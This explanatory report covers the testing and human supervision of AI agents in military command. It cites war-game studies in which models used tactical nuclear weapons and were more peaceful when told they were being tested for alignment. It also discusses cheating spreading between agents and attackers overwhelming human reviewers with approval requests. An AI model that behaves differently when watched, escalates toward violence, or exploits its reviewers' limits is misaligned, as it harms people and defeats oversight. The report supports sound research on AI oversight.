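Researchers have also tested how language models make decisions for a country in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, in which five models, including GPT-4, made military or foreign policy decisions for different nations. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

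In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

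At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly replaced some moves with more extreme ones to represent accidents. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position.

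GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. A force that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines would have thought it very cautious. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2 also played only eight games with a deadline.

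A much larger test found less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common, making up 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

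The two studies measure different things. Payne's figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include a strike, which accounts for perhaps half of Payne's 95 per cent. The set-up probably explains much of the rest. The models in Payne's games could lose, faced opponents that were also escalating, and were assigned a leader's personality, in one case a risk-tolerant one. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap.

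Adding one sentence to a prompt can make models less willing to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to do so from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a statement that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. The chance of winning had the most influence on the answers of 17 models without that statement, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 when it was included. An armed force that announces a safety test may therefore get more peaceful answers than its officers will get when they use the model.

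Language may have a similar effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether asking in Japanese makes models more restrained. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

It's hard to say whether people would do better, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people in the same scenarios. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Outside simulations, no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne cautions that this record may make human restraint look stronger than it is, because leaders have faced few nuclear crises and may have been lucky in some of them. People in a game know that nobody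 will die, and the models may have treated Payne's scenarios as games too.

These studies can't predict how often a fielded agent would recommend escalation, but they show that an agent's caution in one setting is poor evidence of its caution in another. Newer models may behave better or worse than Payne's three and would need their own tests.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more immediate concern is the advice agents give to staff. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and no sign that another run might have given a very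 different one.

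## Can an agent be tested well enough before it is fielded?

Before an armed force fields an agent, testers can show that it does a narrow job well under stated conditions, but they can't yet show that it will do a broad job well throughout a war. The US government has promised something closer to that broader assurance. When the Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026, it said the system would be subject to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

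Richard and colleagues examined whether anyone could keep such a promise. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly about American, British and NATO practice, and interviewed about a dozen people who test, buy or study AI. They conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. Narrower claims may be provable, but many of the methods for proving them are immature.

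### Claims, evidence and argument

An assurance case is a structured justification for trusting a system, made up of claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that bears on those claims, and an argument linking the two. For the agent that plans routes for water trucks, one claim might be that it picks a road strong enough for the trucks at least 99 times out of 100. The evidence might be several hundred test runs. The argument would need to include reasons to think those runs are a good guide to what the agent will do next month, in a district where the enemy is bombing bridges.

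For ordinary equipment, a short argument can link test evidence to claims about performance in the field. An army that tests a sample of truck axles can point out that the rest come from the same factory and will carry similar loads. According to Richard and colleagues, agents weaken this argument more than they weaken the evidence or the claims. A force could run every test its rules require, get good results and still have little reason to expect an agent to behave the same way in the field.

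They also separate the tests from the decision to field a system. Testing produces data, and evaluation compares the data with set criteria. A senior official then weighs the result against military need, cost and schedule. An official who urgently needs an agent might reasonably accept a weak result, but only if the evaluation describes the risk accurately.

### Seven properties and eight assumptions

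The properties that make agents useful also make them hard to test, and Richard and colleagues list seven. An agent keeps memories between sessions, changes its priorities as circumstances change, and gains access to more tools and databases over time. It can put together actions that no designer listed, and it chooses its own sources of information. Small differences between runs add up from step to step. An agent also hands work to other agents, often in ordinary sentences.

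These properties conflict with eight assumptions behind established test methods. The assumptions fall into four groups: specifiability (testers can describe the system well enough in advance to design tests for it), stability (that description stays accurate), composability (tests of the parts help predict how the whole system will behave), and supervisability (a person can control the system).

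| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent assembles new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The system's connections are fixed before deployment | The agent may gain tools, databases and subagents later |
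| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Differences build up during a run, and memory links one run to the next |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody formally changes the system | Memory changes the agent without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
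| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to step in | The agent is opaque, changes over time and delegates work quickly |

### Describing an agent in advance

Nobody can test every case, so testers use equivalence partitioning, which divides the possible cases into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and try a few from each. To test a program that checks trucks against a bridge's 30-tonne limit, they might try one truck well below the limit, one well above it and several close to it. If the program accepts a 20-tonne truck, they can safely assume it will accept a 21-tonne one.

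With the force allocation agent, for example, a tester who sorts cases by type of action would put moving a maintenance unit in the same class as moving the unit that screens the main attack. The first move is usually harmless but the second can be disastrous, and the tester might try only the first and pass both. Sorting units by their current job would separate these two cases, but testers would have to think of every such distinction beforehand. They can list the units and the data feeds, but not every reassignment that an agent might construct from them.

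An agent's choice of sources can also make a test hard to interpret. Suppose testers find that the agent that tracks ships produces a worse picture in fog. If the agent also queried different ships and aircraft in fog than in clear weather, the testers can't tell whether the fog or the choice of sources made the picture worse. They would need many more runs, and a record of every source the agent used, to separate the two effects.

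The list of connected systems can go out of date overnight. When another country's agent joins a coalition network, the network is no longer the one testers certified.

### Two staffs, two plans

Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, even if neither made a mistake, and both plans may be good. A tester therefore can't evaluate the agent by grading one plan, and has to run the problem many times and measure how much the plans differ and how long they take to produce.

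Rabanser and colleagues found such variation even after they turned off the deliberate randomness in every model where they could. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but perform them in a different order. The order can matter a great deal in an operation. For example, an agent might check satellite images before recommending a strike in one run and after recommending it in another.

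Memory can also change an agent between the test and the mission. The agent that tracks ships, for example, carries its past guesses from one watch to the next. Its recorded version is still the one that passed the tests, so current practice doesn't call for a retest. The navy could wipe the memory every morning, but then the relieving officer would lose the up-to-date picture the agent is there to provide.

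Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, measured how far irrelevant memories can change an agent's actions. They gave eight models professional tasks that involved choosing settings for a software tool, and a few stored notes about the user's private life. In one case, the task was to merge a large product catalogue and the notes showed that the user skims novels, which is no reason to choose a quick check of the data over a comprehensive one. With such notes, the models changed between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings for the worse, depending on the model. With neutral notes, the figure was 5 to 12 per cent.

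These rates are a worst case, because the researchers refined each scenario to maximise the effect. When they used notes written for a different scenario, the effect fell to 85 per cent of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent in GPT-5.4. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports a related effect in open-ended advice, where stored details about a user changed the models' stated reasoning. Neither study tested a military agent, but one that remembers a commander's impatience with slow reports might let that affect how thoroughly it verifies a target.

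Testers also have no standard way to distinguish goal drift from a sensible change of priorities, although researchers have proposed several measures of it.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the route-planning agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, testers set this chance to 5 per cent:

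(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1 per cent.

For n runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

A 1 per cent failure rate might be acceptable for a route planner whose work an officer checks. But US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, and an agent that misjudged 1 per cent of them would make three or four mistakes a day. Rabanser and colleagues cite a far stricter American target for civil aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by trial alone would take about three billion flight hours without such an error.

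Aviation relies heavily on the argument in an assurance case. American regulators require flight-critical software to run the same way every time, so a limited number of tests can represent a vast number of flights. A language-model agent is not guaranteed to behave that consistently.

The 1 per cent limit also assumes that the runs are independent, which may not hold if the agent carries memories between them. Suppose testers divide the 300 runs into 30 sessions of ten, and the agent keeps its memory only within each session. If what it learns in the first run determines how the other nine turn out, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. If the agent keeps its memory through all 300 runs, in the worst case they count as a single trial, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

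Wiping the memory before each run makes the runs independent again, but the results then apply only to an agent with an empty memory, which the fielded agent has only on its first day. It would be better to prepare 300 copies of the agent, each with a different realistic history, and run each copy once. If all succeeded, the 1 per cent limit would apply to agents with histories like those.

An enemy who adapts can also make an agent fail far more often than it would in testing. Suppose the agent always fails in one unusual situation, which makes up a thousandth of the test cases, and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate in the test conditions is 0.1 per cent, so it has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300 runs. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can create that situation deliberately. If the enemy manages this in a fifth of the agent's missions, the failure rate will rise to about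 20 per cent.

With 3,000 runs, testers would probably find this weakness, but they could easily miss one that was ten times rarer. An enemy might be able to exploit that rarer weakness just as often. Testers therefore also need a red team, a group that deliberately attacks the agent. A red team can find weaknesses that random cases miss, but finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

### When the parts pass and the whole fails

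Testers usually test a system's components first and then concentrate on the connections between them. This works when a specification defines what passes through each connection. But agents often communicate in sentences that one writes and another interprets, so testing each agent separately doesn't cover what it will receive from the others.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two models. Each model alone produced unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time, but the attacker got it 43 per cent of the time by using both. This was deliberate misuse, and the models weren't part of a command system, but it shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

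Testing the assembled system is necessary but can be inconclusive. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. A force that saw an improvement that small in an exercise could not tell whether it came from the new design or from chance.

### What testers can still prove

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case could make about an agent. The table states each claim in plain terms, with one way to test it and the main difficulty.

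| Claim | How testers could support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can be trusted with a defined mission | Define the role and conditions, then sample across them | A war is harder to define than road traffic |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the result looks good | Grade the steps as well as the outcome | Human review is slow, and AI graders make mistakes |
| Software checks dangerous actions against rules first | Try to make the agent break each rule | Somebody has to turn intentions into precise rules |
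| Testers can distinguish changed behaviour from random variation | Repeat identical cases many times | A good average can hide unstable cases |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay runs with one memory altered | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on a false belief in time | Plant an error, correct it and look for what remains | The error may do damage before the correction spreads |
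| Testers can measure and explain how the whole differs from its parts | Test the whole system in several arrangements | There are too many combinations to test them all |
| Testers can see what agents pass to one another | Distort messages and follow the effects | Standard records of delegation are still emerging |
| Testers can trace failures and the spread of errors | Insert known faults where agents hand over work | Plausible false statements are harder to catch than malformed ones |
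| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the group | Monitor the group for gradual change | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The claim about a defined mission draws on how developers test self-driving cars. They specify an operational design domain, meaning the types of road, weather and speeds the car is designed for, and then test across that range. A domain for the route-planning agent might be advice on moving loads of up to thirty tonnes within one district, using road data less than a day old. If the data were older, the agent would have to hand the job back to the officer. An enemy can force an operation outside the agent's domain, but the officer would at least know that the test results no longer applied.

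Testers also need to examine the whole trajectory, because an agent can reach a good answer through a faulty process. For example, it might pick a safe road by luck, without ever checking the river level. Reading hundreds of trajectories takes people a long time, so developers often have another language model do the grading. Rewording the grading instructions can change these graders' verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions alone raised the graders' rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider these graders better suited to sorting cases for human review than to certifying an agent.

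The firmest evidence is likely to come from constraints in ordinary software. A small program could block any movement order that lacked an officer's signature, whatever the model's output. Testers can check such a program far more thoroughly than they can check the model. But it can enforce only rules that somebody can state precisely, which is hard to do for an instruction like "respect the commander's intent".

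For everything else, testers can at least measure how much the agent varies from run to run. They might report that it recommended the same road in 18 of 20 runs and took four to eleven minutes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations could require a minimum level of consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to regular use.

### Evidence with an expiry date

An agent keeps changing after a force fields it, so some of the evidence about it can be gathered only then. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that officials have to keep making. Each test result would expire under conditions set in advance, such as when a new model arrives or the agent's behaviour moves outside the measured range. A named person or office would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

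A force could check whether an agent's test results still apply by keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed. It would give the copy some of the real cases that the agent in service is handling and compare the answers. If the answers differed by more than the normal variation between runs, accumulated memory would have changed the agent's behaviour. The copy is kept fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

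The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers get advance approval for a defined range of later changes. An armed force could do the same for an agent, so that a new map database would need only a short check, but a new model would need a full retest.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) already calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. US Army Cyber Command similarly loosens restrictions on its agents step by step.

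But testers may not have enough time. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) asks vendors to enable it to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that this deadline leaves less time for evaluation just when generative models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. They add that a presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

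Thirty days is enough to run thousands of automated trials. It is harder to design realistic cases, give a red team time to find weaknesses and work out what the failures mean. Each new model also makes much of the evidence about the previous one outdated.

There are also fewer people to oversee the testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that staff cuts at the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. Staff who remained said forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons. These figures cover weapons in general, but continuing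 evaluation of agents would need more oversight than a single round of tests.

### The limits of the review

Richard and colleagues could review only public documents, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. Formal documents also leave out much of what experienced testers do. A method may therefore exist without being publicly documented. But without a public method, outsiders, including allies who might have to work alongside an agent, have little basis for trusting the agent.

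The review also contains no experiments. Its finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions is an inference from comparing the properties of agents with what test methods require, so it doesn't show how much the assumptions are weakened. Other research supports parts of this inference. Rabanser and colleagues measured the variation between runs, Dabas and colleagues measured the effect of memory, and Vaid measured how cheating spreads between agents. These studies were all civilian, so they show that the assumptions can fail but not how often they would fail in a headquarters. Many of the proposed remedies are also untested in military use.

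Supervision is the largest gap. The review identifies supervision as an assumption that agents weaken, but doesn't assess how to test it because that would require experiments with people. Yet the Pentagon's assurances about Agent Network depend largely on commanders making every decision.

### Imperfectly tested people and machines

Armed forces already rely on people and machines whose testing was far from complete. No lieutenant has commanded 300 practice battles before the first real one, and navies have gone to war with faulty equipment. The Department of War goes further, stating in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

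Comparing an agent with people is fair, and it is a better test than requiring perfection. In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, judges considered less than half of the human planners' courses of action workable. A force that rejected an agent for failing one time in ten could be left with a staff that fails more often. Testers should therefore give the agent and the existing staff the same cases, and count the time officers spend checking the agent's work.

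But a force knows much more about how people fail than about how agents do. It has long experience of what tired and frightened officers get wrong, and it expands each officer's authority gradually over many years. Officers also differ from one another, so an enemy who learns how to fool one can't count on fooling the rest. If every headquarters uses a copy of the same model, a trick that works in one may work in all of them on the same day.

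Older machines are a poor comparison because they are easier to predict. The Phalanx gun can make mistakes, but it evaluates a target with three simple tests, so engineers can describe in advance the conditions in which it will fire. Nobody can yet describe in advance the conditions in which an agent that plans a campaign will choose a particular action.

How much testing is enough also depends on what the agent may do without a person's approval. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting on its own. For the route-planning agent, 300 varied runs without a failure might justify letting it suggest roads to an officer who knows the district. Those runs would be a weak basis for letting it dispatch the trucks itself, and would provide almost no evidence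 about whether it could choose targets.

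## Can a person supervise agents that work faster than people do?

An officer who knows the district can catch a bad route, but only if she has time to study it before the trucks leave. One person can supervise a few agents if their requests come slowly enough to read. With more agents, or faster ones, the person usually keeps approving requests but stops checking most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 people decided whether to approve a coding agent's commands, and 86 per cent approved one that was clearly dangerous.

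Armed forces can recover some of this lost attention by adding reviewers or by asking people fewer, better questions. Neither helps when a mistake does harm within seconds, because people still can't react fast enough.

### What a supervisor needs

Richard and colleagues conclude from research on human operators that a supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing and will probably do next, the authority to step in, enough time to act before harm occurs, and a manageable workload. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, gives a similar list and adds that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know and see enough to act while a deviation is still small.

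Agents make it hard for a supervisor to know what is going on. The logistics officer may know that her agent checked the river level itself last week, but not that it now leaves this to a subagent. A fuller explanation doesn't always help. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely too much on a system by making its answers seem more plausible.

A supervisor's formal authority over an agent can be useless in practice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that a supervisor must be able to inspect the evidence, change or reject the plan, pause the agent, withdraw its access and restore a safe state. The paper calls a request for approval "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible.

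People who only watch a machine also notice failures later than people who are working with it, and then need time to understand what happened. In studies of remote supervision, the time available often predicted a successful takeover better than the operator's experience did. Operators have the least time when fighting is most intense, which is also when their workload is heaviest. In the force allocation scenario, the agent produces new proposals whenever a unit's status changes, regardless of how many officers are available to read them.

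### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose one operator supervises eight agents, each agent asks for six approvals an hour, and each approval takes 90 seconds to check properly. Checking them all would take 8 × 6 × 1.5 = 72 minutes of the operator's time every hour.

Requests would back up well before checking filled all 60 minutes of each hour, because they don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, the average wait before the operator starts on a request is ut / (2(1 − u)), where t is the time each check takes and u is the share of each hour spent checking.

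| Agents | Requests per hour | Checking time per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 18 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 4 | 24 | 36 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 6 | 36 | 54 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| 8 | 48 | 72 minutes | Keeps growing |

With eight agents, the operator has three bad options. The first is to approve about eight requests an hour without reading them. The second is to let those requests queue, but 64 would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour watch, and the newest would wait another 96 minutes. The third is to let the agents take a third of their actions without asking, which would cut the checking to 48 minutes an hour, but nobody would review those actions beforehand.

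An enemy can add to reviewers' workload. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear reviewers down with approval requests, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. In a war, an enemy might create dozens of false radar contacts so that an important request arrives among many unimportant ones.

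### Experiments on machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults from nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

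Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Among trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which made this a more common mistake than following wrong advice.

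These results are encouraging, and military training may account for part of the difference. But the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer reviewing an agent's proposal usually sees the proposal first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that seeing the proposal first makes people more likely to agree with it. The cadets also made only ten decisions each, too few for approval to become a habit.

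People may also check a machine less carefully as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its reviewer catches half the errors, so 5 per cent of its outputs are still wrong after review. If the agent improves until it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, and the reviewer becomes less careful and catches one error in twenty, 1.9 per cent are still wrong. Fewer errors remain, but the reviewer now catches errors in only 0.1 per cent of outputs, down from 5 per cent.

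### Patriot and Gaza

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, lacked their normal links to headquarters, and had not trained to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

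A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. It also noted that the coalition had flown 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error had millions of chances to occur. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time and almost no independent information to check the computer against. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988 by disbelieving a system that was right.

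The evidence from Gaza is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers reportedly knew that the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also call reports that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

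There are no public records of the reviews that could settle this. If the 20-second figure is right, a reviewer could have caught a woman misidentified as a man, but not a civilian misidentified as a militant. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the crucial human decision came earlier, when commanders set the software's confidence threshold. Even a careful reviewer would have approved many wrong targets when following a permissive standard.

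### How people oversee software agents

Programmers use AI agents more than people in most other professions do, so they provide the best available evidence on how people supervise agents over a working day. They check only some of an agent's work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2 per cent of software practitioners reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

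Selective checking can work if people choose the tasks carefully. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 developers, found that experienced programmers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex work for themselves. But an armed force that did the same would give up much of the speed and scale it wants from agents.

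Anthropic's experiment measured how often testers refused the dangerous command as approval became routine. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with the command, which never ran. About 17 per cent refused it when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. The operator with eight agents would receive 50 requests in just over an hour.

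Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most human approvals in its own product with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Officers would probably take more care when lives depended on their decisions, but they would also be tired and under pressure to approve quickly.

Less obvious mistakes are hard to find even with several minutes to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of those 43 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, including time spent directing the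 agent. Ninety seconds may therefore be too short for reviewing anything complicated.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came between the failure and the defect, though these numbers are small. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded heart and breathing data but couldn't tell from it who had found the defect, so a commander probably couldn't use a wristband to detect that an officer has stopped checking.

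Better displays give supervisors only limited help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. In one, participants recognised a wrong answer 39 per cent of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. Many participants accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. With a new display later built around the list, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. For the plan to open a port, a line reading "assumes the tanker docks on day two" would probably be more useful than a diagram of how the agent reached its answer.

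Supervision may also erode the skills it depends on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument and recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, keeping up their skills and building deliberate pauses into the software. Armed forces already rotate watches and practise for equipment failures, so the first three would be easy to adopt. Pauses would be harder to accept, because they reduce the speed that made the agent attractive.

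### Three ways to supervise

**Approving every action** suits actions that are rare, slow and irreversible. A person who spends 90 seconds on each request can review at most 40 an hour. An agent that acts every ten seconds produces 360 requests an hour and would need nine dedicated reviewers.

The requests also have to be understandable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. An officer asked to approve "reassign unit 12" isn't told the effect either. She could judge the request much better if it read "leave the main attack without a screen for six hours".

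**Approving a plan with limits** reduces the number of decisions the officer has to make. The officer might approve a route, a departure time and a maximum detour, and the agent would have to ask again before going outside those limits. Suppose a plan takes ten minutes to check and lasts two hours. Eight agents would need 40 minutes of attention per hour. If enemy action forced each agent to make a new plan every half hour, they would need 160 minutes per hour. This design fails when the situation changes faster than people can review new plans.

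People seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests, though a plan contains more to disagree with. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight designs with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based designs, but participants' ability to correct such actions once they appeared did not improve to the same degree. A plan also can't show mistakes the agent has yet to make. If an officer approves a plan to strike a missile battery on day four, the plan won't show the agent entering the wrong coordinates on day three.

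**Watching with the power to stop** doesn't slow the agent, but it works only if the operator can notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send the order before the harm occurs. Watching several agents adds delay, because an operator who looks at eight screens in turn, for ten seconds each, leaves each screen unwatched for 70 seconds at a time.

The operator also needs a working link and a safe way to stop the agents. Some of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable, and one preferred to stop it and start again. Restarting is reasonable for a computer program, but a commander can't restart an attack after half the aircraft have dropped their bombs.

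Most agents will need a mixture of these designs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

An armed force should measure whether its supervisors catch mistakes. A high approval rate could mean that the agent's proposals are excellent or that supervisors aren't reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject proposals, and why. A force could also test supervisors by inserting proposals it knows are bad, as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans, as long as software blocks any that they approve. Sahoo's proposed Control Quality Score would track the state of human control continuously.

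### Must a person make every decision to kill?

Some people conclude that human control at high speed is already nominal and that armed forces should admit it. They argue that a person with one second to veto a shot is mainly there to take the blame. In their view, the useful human decisions come earlier, when engineers design and test the system and commanders limit where, when and against what it may fire. The United States made a related argument in UN talks in 2018, that the key issue was whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions. The Tornado case gives this view some support, because better training and stricter firing rules might have saved the crew, even though a minute to think did not.

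Others hold that decisions to kill must stay with a person, even if that means acting more slowly or losing military advantage. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life and so should never decide to take one. That objection would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Project Ploughshares wants the human role to be "a core design principle", and doubts that control is meaningful when an operator approves a target chosen by a system whose reasoning the operator can't understand.

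Both sides have reason to consider a 20-second glance worthless. They disagree about whether limits set in advance can replace a decision about a particular person. A commander who sets limits has hours to think, but doesn't know who will be near the target. Relying on limits also requires good evidence that the agent will stay within them and behave acceptably inside them, and testers can't yet provide that evidence for a broad task.

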